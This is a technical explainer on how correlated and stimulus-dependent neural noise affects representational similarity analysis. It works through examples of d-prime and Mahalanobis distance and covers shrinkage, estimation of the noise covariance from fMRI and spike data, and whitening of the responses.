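# Representational similarity analysis under correlated and stimulus-dependent noise

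## What the analysis measures and why noise changes it

Representational similarity analysis is a neuroscience method for describing how a population of neurons responds to a set of stimuli, and for comparing that description across brain areas, individuals, species and artificial neural networks. The description is a table of the distances between the responses to each pair of stimuli. Researchers check how closely this table resembles one from another brain, or from a computer model that received the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* to connect recordings of brain activity, measurements of behavior and computational models, which were hard to relate quantitatively. Psychologists had long worked out such distances from behavior alone, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry*.

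Neurons' responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next. Averaging over many presentations hides this variability, so the distance between two average responses does not reflect it. But an animal that must act on what it has just seen has only one response to use, and whether it can tell two stimuli apart from that response depends on the variability as well as the averages.

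### From responses to a table of distances

Suppose a researcher records from 100 neurons while showing an animal a picture. The researcher reduces each neuron's activity to a single number, typically the count of spikes (brief electrical pulses) in a fixed window after the picture appears. This list of 100 numbers is the population response. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each number instead comes from a voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and in an artificial network each number is the activation of a unit. The term "channel" refers to a neuron, voxel or unit.

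A list of 100 numbers is also a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one per neuron. With two neurons the space is an ordinary plane: the first neuron's activity gives the horizontal position and the second neuron's the vertical. Repeated presentations of one picture produce a cloud of points, and the average response is the center of the cloud. Every stimulus has its own center. The simplest distance between two of them is the Euclidean one, the length of the straight line from one center to the other:

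$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\sum_{p}(\mu_{ip}-\mu_{jp})^2}$$

where $\mu_{ip}$ is the average response of neuron $p$ to stimulus $i$. Other measures are in use as well, a popular one being one minus the correlation between the two average responses.

The dissimilarity matrix, often called an RDM, holds these distances for all pairs, with one row and one column per stimulus. It is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal, so $K$ stimuli give $K(K-1)/2$ separate distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a case where such matrices change clearly from one stage of processing to the next. In macaque monkeys, the middle face patches, small regions that respond to faces, responded similarly to different individuals seen from the same angle. The anterior face patch, further along the pathway, responded similarly to the same individual seen from different angles.

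Comparing the raw activity of two brains requires knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which neuron in the other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this the correspondency problem. The two recordings may contain different numbers of neurons, and a unit in a computer model may have no counterpart in the brain. Researchers can try to estimate a mapping, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this is difficult and generally takes a separate set of data. Dissimilarity matrices avoid the problem because their rows and columns are stimuli, and the experimenter can show the same stimuli to both brains and to the model. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a recent paper, used 24 object conditions, giving 276 distances per matrix, to compare electrical recordings from the scalp, fMRI responses and the layers of an artificial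 network, which have no channels in common.

This works because the Euclidean distance does not depend on how the neurons are numbered, and it does not change if all the centers rotate together in the space. As a result, the matrix no longer shows which neurons carry a difference. For example, the distance is 2 whether one neuron changes its average response by 2 or 100 neurons each change theirs by 0.2.

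### Describing the noise

Response noise is the variation of the population response across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. The term does not imply that the variation is purely random. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, mention changes in arousal and attention among its possible causes.

The noise covariance, written $\Sigma$, summarizes the size and shape of the cloud around an average response. It is a square table with one row and one column per neuron. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons, and each other entry measures how the noise of two neurons varies together. Dividing that entry by the product of the two neurons' standard deviations gives their noise correlation, a number between −1 and 1. When it is positive, the two neurons tend to fire above their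 averages on the same trials. Signal correlation instead compares the average responses of two neurons across stimuli. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* points out that noise correlations, unlike signal correlations, can only be measured by recording both neurons simultaneously.

Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, so for two neurons the cloud of responses is round. A noise correlation or a difference in variance between the neurons stretches the cloud into an ellipse, so noise can be non-isotropic without being correlated. Noise is stimulus-dependent if its covariance changes from one stimulus to another, as it usually does in real neurons. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, note that a neuron's trial-to-trial variability grows roughly in proportion to its firing rate.

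The measure that brings averages and noise together is d-prime. Take a linear decoder, a rule that forms a weighted sum of the responses and compares it with a threshold. Two stimuli give two average values of that sum, and the noise makes the sum fluctuate around each of them. The gap between the averages, divided by the standard deviation of the fluctuation, says how well those particular weights separate the stimuli. D-prime is the largest value that any choice of weights can reach. If both stimuli have noise covariance $\Sigma$ and their average responses differ by the vector $\Delta\mu$, then

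$$d'=\sqrt{\Delta\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu}$$

and the best weights are $w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Heller and David use the square of this quantity as their measure of decoding. It is also the Mahalanobis distance, the distance between two averages in units of the noise. When the noise is isotropic with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to the Euclidean distance divided by $\sigma$.

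### Two neurons, worked through

Let two neurons each have noise variance 1 and let their noise correlation be 0.8. The noise is Gaussian and the same for every stimulus, with covariance

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix point along the long and short axes of the noise ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. Along the long axis, the two neurons' responses rise or fall together, with variance 1.8. Along the short axis, one neuron's response rises while the other's falls, with variance 0.2.

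In arbitrary units of activity, stimulus A evokes an average response of (10, 10) in the two neurons. Stimulus B raises both responses by $\sqrt{2}$, to (11.41, 11.41). Stimulus C raises the first by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount, to (11.41, 8.59). B and C are both 2 units from A, but B differs from A along the long axis of the noise and C differs along the short axis.

The best decoder for telling A from B adds the two responses. The sum is 2.83 higher for B. Its noise variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, because the shared fluctuations add up, so the standard deviation is 1.90 and d-prime is 2.83/1.90 = 1.49. The best decoder for telling A from C subtracts the second response from the first. The difference is also 2.83 higher for C, but subtraction cancels most of the shared noise and leaves a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.63 and d-prime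 is 4.47. The same d-prime values can be calculated from the eigenvalues, as $2/\sqrt{1.8}$ and $2/\sqrt{0.2}$.

D-prime converts into accuracy in one step. The weighted sum has a bell-shaped distribution for each stimulus, and the two bell curves have equal width and lie d-prime standard deviations apart. If both stimuli are equally frequent, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at half of d-prime from each. The decoder is right unless the noise carries the response across the threshold, so

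$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. That comes to about 77% for A and B and 99% for A and C. A nonlinear decoder could not improve on this, since with equal Gaussian noise the weighted sum keeps everything in the response that bears on the choice. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe the error rate as the overlap of the two curves. More exactly, for two equally frequent stimuli it is half of the area that the curves share, which for A and B is 46%, for an error rate of 23%.

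With isotropic noise of unit variance, d-prime would be 2 for both pairs and accuracy would be 84%. The correlation lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points for one pair and raises it by 15 for the other, although each neuron's noise variance is unchanged.

The remaining pair, B and C, evokes the same average response from the first neuron, so that neuron alone cannot distinguish them. The second neuron alone gives a d-prime of 2.83 and an accuracy of 92%. The first neuron still helps, because its deviation from its average predicts much of the second neuron's deviation on the same trial. A decoder that subtracts 0.8 times the first response from the second removes the predictable part, which cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and raises d-prime to 4.71.

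| Pair | Euclidean distance | d-prime, isotropic noise | Accuracy, isotropic noise | d-prime, correlation 0.8 | Accuracy, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 84% | 1.49 | 77% |
| A and C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 84% | 4.47 | 99% |
| B and C | 2.83 | 2.83 | 92% | 4.71 | 99% |

A and B are as far apart as A and C in Euclidean distance, but the d-prime for A and C is three times as high. If B moves outward along the same diagonal until it is 3 away from A, A and B become further apart than A and C. Their d-prime rises only to 2.24, however, and the decoder still gets 13% of trials wrong, against about 1% for A and C. B would have to be 6 away from A for the two pairs to be equally easy to tell apart. At any distance between 2 and 6, the Euclidean matrix puts the two pairs in the wrong order. Researchers often compare matrices by rank correlation, but this does not solve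 the problem, because rank correlation uses only the order of the distances and the noise has changed that order.

A correlation of 0.8 is far larger than experimenters find in real neurons. Heller and David put the values in the literature on the order of 0.1 or 0.01. With 0.1 in the two-neuron example, the accuracies would be 83% and 85%, a difference small enough to ignore. The difference is larger in a large population because small correlations add up. Take 100 neurons of unit variance in which every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. The variance is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 along the direction in which all of them rise together, and 0.9 in every direction at right angles to it. Two stimuli 2 apart allow an accuracy of 62% along the first direction and 85% along any of the others. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 76% and 84%. Real correlations are not uniform like this, but Heller and David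 report that a few shared dimensions dominate the noise in recorded populations, and the direction of a difference matters a lot when that is the case.

### The general rule

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart depends on how much their response distributions overlap. This overlap depends on both the distance between the average responses and the direction of their difference relative to the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, isotropic and the same for every stimulus, a larger Euclidean distance always means better discriminability, whether measured by d-prime, by the accuracy of the best possible decoder, or by the information that the response carries about the stimulus. If the noise is Gaussian and the same for every stimulus but not isotropic, the same is true of the Mahalanobis distance,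 which a researcher can compute by first transforming the responses so that their noise becomes isotropic (whitening). For noise that is neither Gaussian nor constant across stimuli, Kriegeskorte and Wei called the best treatment an unresolved issue. Two stimuli with the same average response are at distance zero under either measure, but a nonlinear decoder can partly separate them if one produces a wider scatter than the other.

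In the teaching notebook *Representational geometry & noise*, Guo and Schütt check the Gaussian cases by simulation. They generated 100 noisy responses to each of ten stimuli, trained a linear decoder on every pair of stimuli, and compared its accuracy with the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. The Euclidean distance predicted accuracy better under isotropic noise, and the Mahalanobis distance did under correlated noise. Because they chose the noise and computed the Mahalanobis distance with the true covariance, the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't test how well the approach works on a real recording, where the covariance is unknown.

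*The Sign Rule and Beyond* sums up earlier theory as showing that noise correlations can improve a neural code, worsen it or make little difference. They can even improve coding for some stimuli and worsen it for others within one population. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider two neurons whose average responses trace out a circle as a stimulus changes continuously, the way the orientation of an edge does when it rotates. A positive noise correlation stretches the noise along the same diagonal at every point on the circle. Neighboring stimuli become harder to tell apart where the circle runs along this diagonal and easier to tell apart where it cuts across. A stimulus can also be hard to tell from its neighbors but easy to tell from one on the far side of the circle, because the line to the far side runs in a different direction.

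Plain distances between averages are still useful in several cases. Some questions concern how an area arranges its stimuli, such as whether it places all faces close together. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that such clustering matters in its own right because it helps other areas group items and ignore their differences. An artificial network that gives the same output every time has no noise to serve as a unit. And if most of the variability comes from the recording equipment, a distance in units of that noise partly describes the equipment. The most common obstacle to using d-prime is probably a shortage of trials, since it requires an estimate of the covariance. In Heller and David's simulation of two neurons with a fairly strong covariance of 0.4, the estimates became dependable only at around 100 presentations of each stimulus, more than most experiments with behaving animals can provide.

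## Deciding which variability counts as noise and estimating it

D-prime depends on which fluctuations a researcher counts as noise. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real variability in neural activity from electrical noise in the instruments, physiological noise caused by breathing and the heartbeat, and noise caused by head motion. Neural variability limits every part of the brain that reads the population's activity, whereas the other kinds limit only the experimenter, because they add error to the recording.

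### Neural noise and measurement noise

If the two kinds of noise are independent, their covariances add, and repeated trials reveal only the sum:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{neural}}+\Sigma_{\text{measurement}}$$

Adding measurement noise to neural noise can change which pairs of stimuli appear easier to tell apart. Suppose that two pairs of stimuli are each 2 units apart, along different axes of the noise. For the first pair, the neural noise has variance 1 along the axis and the measurement noise has variance 3. For the second pair, the neural noise has variance 3 and the measurement noise is negligible. A brain area that reads these responses can reach a d-prime of 2 for the first pair and 1.15 for the second. An experimenter who uses the summed variance gets 1 for the first pair and 1.15 for the second, and concludes that the second pair is easier to tell apart.

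The neural covariance is the right one for asking what the brain can discriminate, and d-prime computed from the recording is a lower bound on the neural d-prime of the recorded channels. To ask how well the experimenter can tell the patterns apart, the right choice is the total covariance. Using it to give noisy channels less weight can also make distances more reliable, whatever the source of the noise. Kay and colleagues point out that without a specific model of each source, nobody knows how much of the measured noise is neural. This problem is probably smaller for spike counts than for fMRI, although errors in assigning spikes to neurons add some measurement noise.

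Arousal and movement are a disputed case. They change the activity of neurons, so their effects are not measurement errors. But other brain areas may receive the same arousal signal and be able to correct for it, in which case it does not limit them. Kay and colleagues mention a broader view, that some of what researchers call noise reflects cognitive processes that the experiment does not control. A researcher who records pupil size or running speed can split the covariance into two parts:

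$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\mathrm{E}_a[\Sigma(a)]+\mathrm{Cov}_a[\mu(a)]$$

Here $a$ is the arousal level. The first term is the average noise covariance at a fixed level, and the second is the covariance that arises because the average response $\mu(a)$ changes with the level.

The choice of what to count as noise can greatly affect accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 neurons with noise correlations of 0.1, accuracy was 62% for two stimuli that differ along the direction of the shared noise. If arousal causes all of the shared fluctuation, removing its effect raises accuracy to 85%. The higher figure describes the brain only if the areas that read the population can correct for arousal, which can't be determined from a recording of the population alone. Reporting both figures would be reasonable.

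### What fMRI residuals contain

In fMRI, researchers usually fit a regression model to each voxel's activity over time and treat the residuals, which the model does not explain, as noise. These residuals mix neural fluctuations with effects of breathing, heartbeat, head motion and the scanner. They also contain any error in the modeled response to the stimulus.

Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, measured noise correlations between voxels in rest scans and in the residuals from a task scan. Seventeen people viewed blocks of faces and scenes in one session and looked at a fixed point with no task in another. For each voxel that responded more to faces, the researchers averaged its correlations with all the voxels that responded more to scenes, and vice versa. To get the residuals, they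 removed the average signal of the whole brain, six estimates of head motion, and signals from white matter and the fluid-filled ventricles. They then removed the average response at each time point of the stimulus cycle, which avoids assuming a shape for the response.

Across voxels, the two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Bejjanki and colleagues call the correlations "fairly stable", but on this evidence a rest scan is a poor substitute for task residuals. By either measure, a classifier did better with voxels that had high noise correlations with the opposite group than with voxels that had low ones. The highly correlated voxels were also slightly more selective for faces or scenes, so the researchers ran a simulation that held selectivity fixed. Accuracy rose steadily as they raised the correlation between the two groups of voxels from 0 to 0.22, because a decoder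 can subtract the shared noise, as it could for stimuli A and C in the two-neuron example.

None of this shows that the underlying neurons have such correlations. Each voxel reflects thousands of neurons, and blood oxygenation changes over a wider area than the neural activity that causes it. Processing also adds correlations. For example, Bejjanki and colleagues smoothed their images over 5 millimeters, with voxels about 3 millimeters wide, which mixes the noise of neighboring voxels. Removing the whole-brain average probably also removes some neural variability, since arousal affects much of the brain at once. A Mahalanobis distance based on fMRI residuals therefore describes how well the processed voxel patterns can be told apart.

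### Residuals, pooling and the number of trials

With repeated trials, the residual is the response on one trial minus the average response to that stimulus, $e_{it}=r_{it}-\bar r_i$. For $K$ stimuli with $n$ trials each, the pooled estimate of the covariance is

$$S=\frac{1}{K(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_{it}\,e_{it}^{T}$$

The divisor is $K(n-1)$ because the calculation estimates $K$ stimulus averages from the same trials. Kay and colleagues warn against pooling the residuals and dividing by $Kn-1$. With three trials per stimulus, that makes the estimated noise variance about a third too small.

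Residuals from a regression need a similar correction for the number of regressors. rsatoolbox, an open-source Python package for representational similarity analysis, divides by the number of residuals minus one by default and leaves the correction to the user. With 200 time points and 50 regressors, this default makes variances a quarter too small and d-prime values 15% too high, but it doesn't change the order of the distances within one matrix. Successive fMRI measurements are also correlated, so 200 time points hold less information than 200 independent trials.

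The larger problem is that the covariance matrix has too many entries to estimate from so few trials. For 200 channels, it has 20,100 separate entries (200 variances and 19,900 covariances), but fifty trials of one stimulus provide only 10,000 numbers. Once the average is subtracted, the 50 residuals span at most 49 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 151 others. The matrix therefore has no inverse, which the formula for d-prime requires. Intuitively, a difference between two averages along a direction with no noise would be infinitely easy to detect.

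Pooling 20 stimuli with 50 trials each gives 980 independent residuals, enough to make the estimated noise covariance matrix for 200 channels invertible, but the estimate is still inaccurate. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, show that the largest eigenvalues of an estimated covariance matrix are too large and the smallest too small. If the true noise has variance 1 in every direction, the theory they cite puts the estimated eigenvalues between about 0.3 and 2.1 for this number of channels and residuals. Inverting the matrix turns 0.3 into 3.3, so the squared Mahalanobis distance along that direction is more than three times too large.

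### Shrinkage

Shrinkage replaces the estimate $S$ with a weighted average of $S$ and a simpler matrix $T$, the target:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)S+\lambda T$$

Ledoit and Wolf use a target with the same variance for every channel, the average of the variances in $S$, and no covariances. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix is

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$$

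where $\beta^2$ is the expected squared error of $S$, and $\alpha^2$ is the squared difference between the true covariance and the target. The estimate thus moves further toward the target when the data are scarce, and less far when the true covariance looks nothing like it. Neither quantity is known in practice, but Ledoit and Wolf showed how to estimate the weight from the data. In their simulations the result was more accurate than $S$ even for very small numbers of observations and channels, usually by a lot.

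Equal variances are a crude assumption for neurons with very different firing rates. By default, rsatoolbox uses a variant by Schäfer and Strimmer that keeps each channel's variance and shrinks only the covariances. Kay and colleagues use the same kind of target but choose the weight by held-out likelihood. They estimate the covariance from 80% of the data, try weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, and keep the one whose fitted model gives the highest probability density to the other 20%.

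In the two-neuron example, shrinkage with $\lambda=0.25$ reduces the covariance from 0.8 to 0.6 and changes the variances along the two noise axes from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.6 and 0.4. D-prime for A and B rises from 1.49 to 1.58, and d-prime for A and C falls from 4.47 to 3.16. With $\lambda=1$, both are 2. Full shrinkage toward Ledoit and Wolf's target gives the Euclidean distance divided by a constant, while full shrinkage toward a diagonal matrix of the channels' variances gives the distance after scaling each channel by its own noise. Two laboratories that both report Mahalanobis distances may therefore be using different measures if one has many more trials and so shrinks less.

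Shrinkage can also remove real structure. In an example with 74 neurons and 23 trials from *Stochastic Block Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025), shrinkage under a weak prior greatly reduced some high covariances within groups of neurons. Also, the best weight for the covariance may not be the best for its inverse, which the distance uses. Ledoit and Wolf's later estimator, from *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (2022), keeps the eigenvectors of $S$ and shrinks the inverse eigenvalues instead.

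### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Individual covariances are hard to estimate. In a simulation of 100 neurons, Heller and David found that even with more than 100 trials, estimates of a true covariance of 0.04 had a standard deviation of about 0.14. The direction in which the population's noise is largest was much easier to estimate. When the variances of the noise dimensions fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the direction estimated from 50 trials had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the true one (1 is a perfect match). When the noise was independent and about equal across neurons, no direction stood out and the estimated directions were poor.

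One method reduces the data to two dimensions for each pair of stimuli. The first axis runs along the difference between the two average responses, $\Delta\mu$. The second is the part of the noise covariance's first eigenvector, $e_1$, that is at right angles to $\Delta\mu$. Projecting every trial onto this plane leaves a covariance matrix with three separate entries, which can be estimated well from a few dozen trials.

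The plane contains everything a linear decoder needs if the noise consists of one shared fluctuation plus independent noise of equal variance $\sigma^2$ in each neuron. With $s$ as the extra variance along $e_1$, the best weights are then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\Delta\mu-\frac{s\,(e_1^{T}\Delta\mu)}{\sigma^2+s}\,e_1\right)$$

which is a combination of $\Delta\mu$ and $e_1$. The 100 neurons with uniform correlations are a case of this. If the noise has more shared dimensions, the plane misses some of the information. Adding a second or third noise axis helped in Heller and David's simulations, but only when there were many trials.

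The two-dimensional method was tested on 52 units in the auditory cortex of a ferret, with 50 repeats of each sound. One task was to tell a burst of noise from the same burst with a faint tone in it. The average responses were similar, and part of the shared variability lay along their difference, $\Delta\mu$. The two-dimensional method gave a higher d-prime on held-out trials than projecting onto $\Delta\mu$ alone, with as few as 20 trials. In the other task, which used two bursts about an octave apart, the shared variability did not line up with $\Delta\mu$, and the two methods performed about equally.

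In a dissimilarity matrix, each pair of stimuli gets its own plane. Leaving out dimensions can only lower the true d-prime, and the loss may be larger for some pairs than for others, so the method could distort the pattern of distances even while it makes each distance more reliable. Heller and David tested decoding of single pairs, which does not show whether this distortion occurs.

### Generative modelling of signal and noise

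The method of Kay and colleagues keeps all the channels and estimates two covariances. The noise covariance describes variation across trials of one stimulus, and the signal covariance describes how the true average responses vary across stimuli. Averaging over $n$ trials leaves $1/n$ of the noise variance in place, so the covariance of the measured averages is

$$\Sigma_{\text{averages}}=\Sigma_{\text{signal}}+\frac{1}{n}\Sigma_{\text{noise}}$$

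The algorithm estimates the noise covariance by pooling the residuals over stimuli and applying shrinkage. It then computes the covariance of the averages, also with shrinkage, and subtracts the noise covariance divided by $n$. With few data, the subtraction can give an impossible negative variance in some direction. In that case the algorithm finds the nearest valid covariance matrix, updates the noise estimate to match, and repeats until both matrices stop changing.

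In simulations with known signal and noise covariances and 50 stimuli, extra trials improved the estimate of the signal covariance only up to a point. With 5 trials per stimulus, extra stimuli brought the estimate close to the truth, and about 100 stimuli were enough to estimate both covariances well. Kay and colleagues therefore recommend using many stimuli rather than many trials per stimulus when the goal is to estimate the covariances. More trials are better for accurate averages of individual stimuli.

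They also applied the method to fMRI data from a face-responsive region at 330 points on the brain's surface, with 10,000 images shown three times each. Three trials are far too few to estimate the noise for one image, but pooling across images gives 20,000 independent residuals for estimating 54,615 covariance entries. Estimates from a quarter of the images were similar to those from a separate sixteenth. Across eight people, the noise had an effective dimensionality (roughly, the number of directions that hold most of the variance) of 9 to 18, compared with 2 to 4 for the signal. For the 515 images that everyone had seen, the main signal dimension agreed better between people than the main dimension of the plain averages. This is good evidence for the signal estimate, but d-prime also depends on the noise estimate, which this comparison tests only indirectly.

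The method does not improve the average response to any single stimulus, so it does not by itself correct a table of distances. It assumes that the noise is independent of the signal. Kay and colleagues say this assumption fails for spikes, because the variance of spike counts grows with the firing rate and neurons' firing rates often scale up and down together across a population.

### Wishart process models

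When stimuli vary continuously, such as edges at different orientations, there is a compromise between one covariance for all stimuli and a separate one for each. Nejatbakhsh, Garon and Williams (2023), in *Estimating Noise Correlations Across Continuous Conditions With Wishart Processes*, let the covariance change smoothly with the stimulus $x$, so that trials of similar stimuli inform each other:

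$$\Sigma(x)=L\left(U(x)U(x)^{T}+\Lambda(x)\right)L^{T}$$

The matrix $L$ is the same for all stimuli and is initialized from the pooled covariance. $U(x)$ has one row per channel and usually few columns, each of which adds one pattern of shared noise. $\Lambda(x)$ is diagonal. The entries of $U$ and $\Lambda$ follow Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. The researcher chooses how smooth these functions are by held-out likelihood.

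One test used 192 channels in the motor cortex of a monkey preparing to reach for one of 48 targets, arranged in three rings. Over eight random splits of the trials, the model had a higher held-out likelihood than the pooled covariance, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage for each target, and weighted averages of pooled and separate covariances. When the researchers left out the middle ring, the model's predictions for it were about as good as estimates from that ring's own trials. A second test used 81 neurons in mouse visual cortex and 40 moving gratings, with only 13 training trials for each grating. The model again did better than the alternatives. It did best with no columns in $U$, so that only $\Lambda$ changed with the stimulus, and its covariances resembled the pooled one. The model also smooths the average responses, which may account for part of its advantage in both tests.

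The Wishart model needs stimuli with a known, smooth arrangement, and Nejatbakhsh and colleagues leave natural images to future work. It is also slow, taking about 80 seconds on a graphics processor for 100 neurons and 80 stimuli, compared with 0.3 seconds for Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. Ye and Wei (2026), in *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, tested the model in simulations by using it to estimate Fisher information, a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the stimulus. It did fairly well with few dimensions, but its errors grew substantially as dimensions were added, and it failed on non-Gaussian noise. Their more flexible method, flow matching, had the highest held-out likelihood in each of six recordings from mouse visual cortex, reduced to 200 dimensions.

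### Checking whether one covariance is enough

For spike counts, a quick first check is to plot each neuron's variance against its average response. If the variance grows in proportion to the average, taking the square root of the counts makes it roughly constant. For example, counts with averages of 25 and 100, and variances equal to those averages, become values near 5 and 10, each with a variance of about 0.25. The distances are then between transformed responses, and the transformation does not correct for noise correlations that change with the stimulus.

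Held-out likelihood tests the whole covariance. The researcher sets aside some trials of each stimulus, estimates a pooled covariance and separate ones from the rest, and computes for each held-out residual $e$

$$\log p(e)=-\tfrac12\left(e^{T}\Sigma^{-1}e+\log|\Sigma|+P\log 2\pi\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of channels. The covariance with the higher average predicts new trials better. With more channels than trials, the separate covariances have no inverse and lose automatically, as Nejatbakhsh and colleagues found with the monkey data. Reducing the data to a few dimensions first makes the comparison possible.

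Noise can vary between stimuli even when a pooled covariance gives a higher log-likelihood on held-out trials than a separate covariance for each stimulus. Take 10 uncorrelated channels and 20 stimuli, where the noise variance is 1 for half of the stimuli and 2 for the other half. If the true covariances were known, using the separate ones instead of the pooled one would raise the log-likelihood by 0.29 per trial. But with 50 training trials per stimulus, estimation error lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.8 per trial more for the separate covariances than for the pooled one, so the pooled one still does better. The two break even at roughly 110 training trials per stimulus.

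A weighted average of the pooled and separate covariances gives a more sensitive test, because a small weight on the separate ones can reveal a real difference without adding all of their error. A researcher can also shuffle the residuals among the stimuli many times and repeat the comparison, which shows how much worse the separate covariances would perform than the pooled one if the noise were the same for every stimulus. If they still perform worse on the real data, but by less than on nearly all the shuffled sets, the noise depends on the stimulus but there are too few trials to estimate each covariance separately.

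## Whitening the responses when all stimuli share one noise covariance

If all stimuli share one noise covariance, a researcher can correct for it by whitening the responses before computing any distances. Whitening transforms the responses so that their noise has variance 1 in every direction. The Euclidean distance between the whitened average responses to two stimuli then equals d-prime. Papers on fMRI usually call this step multivariate noise normalization or prewhitening.

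### The transformation

The first step is the eigendecomposition of the noise covariance,

$$\Sigma=V\Lambda V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors (the axes of the noise cloud), and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues (the variances along them). Replacing each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ gives the inverse square root of the covariance:

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}=V\Lambda^{-1/2}V^{T}$$

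The researcher multiplies every response by this matrix. First $V^{T}$ rotates the responses so that the noise axes line up with the coordinate axes, then $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise, and finally $V$ rotates everything back. The noise covariance becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}=I$, the identity matrix, so every channel has noise variance 1 and the noise is uncorrelated across channels.

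The last step is to compute Euclidean distances between the whitened averages. Since $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is symmetric and its product with itself is $\Sigma^{-1}$, the squared distance is

$$\begin{aligned}\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu\rVert^2&=\Delta\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Delta\mu\\&=\Delta\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu\end{aligned}$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Some papers also divide it by the number of channels, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, do. This doesn't affect the order of the distances within one matrix, but it matters when comparing their size between brain areas with different numbers of channels.

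The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of the channels. More generally, if a matrix $A$ with an inverse transforms all the responses, the difference becomes $A\Delta\mu$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{T}$, and $A$ cancels:

$$(A\Delta\mu)^{T}(A\Sigma A^{T})^{-1}(A\Delta\mu)=\Delta\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Rescaling the channels before whitening makes no difference, and neither does invertible spatial smoothing. This holds exactly only for the true covariance or an unshrunk estimate, because shrinkage toward a simpler matrix depends on the coordinates.

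### Fisher's linear discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant is the linear decoder that reaches d-prime. Its weights maximize the ratio

$$J(w)=\frac{(w^{T}\Delta\mu)^2}{w^{T}\Sigma w}$$

where the numerator is the squared gap and the denominator is the noise variance, as in d-prime. Writing the weights as $w=\Sigma^{-1/2}v$ turns this into

$$J=\frac{(v^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu)^2}{v^{T}v}$$

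The length of $v$ cancels, so only its direction matters. The ratio is largest when $v$ points along the whitened difference $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$, and its maximum is the squared length of that difference, the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the original coordinates the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, the same ones that gave d-prime earlier. After whitening, the best linear decoder simply projects each response onto the line through the two averages and assigns it to the nearer average.

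Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte extend this from pairs to any feature of the stimuli. A feature is a list $f$ with one number per stimulus, for example 1 for faces and −1 for houses. With isotropic noise, the quality of the best linear readout of that feature depends only on the inner products between the average responses. Squared distances contain the same information, apart from the position of the whole set of averages relative to zero activity. If the numbers in $f$ add up to zero, the squared length of the pattern that encodes the feature is

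$$-\tfrac12\,f^{T}D\,f$$

where $D$ is the matrix of squared whitened distances. A researcher can therefore calculate from the matrix alone how well a linear readout separates groups of stimuli, without going back to the responses.

### The two-neuron example

With noise variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the whitening matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}1.49 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 1.49\end{pmatrix}$$

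Each whitened channel is proportional to one neuron's response minus half of the other's, which removes much of the shared fluctuation. Whitening moves the average response to stimulus A from (10, 10) to (7.45, 7.45), B from (11.41, 11.41) to (8.51, 8.51), and C from (11.41, 8.59) to (10.62, 4.29). The Euclidean distances are then 1.49 between A and B, 4.47 between A and C, and 4.71 between B and C, matching the earlier d-prime values.

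These distances also determine how far A lies from the midpoint of B and C. With $f=(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, the formula above gives a squared distance of 5.56, so the distance is 2.36. This is much less than the distance from A to C, because the midpoint lies partly in the direction of B, along which the noise is large.

### Scaling each channel, and whitening by the signal

Univariate noise normalization divides each channel by the standard deviation of its own noise, without correcting for noise correlations between channels. It changes nothing in the two-neuron example because both standard deviations are already 1.

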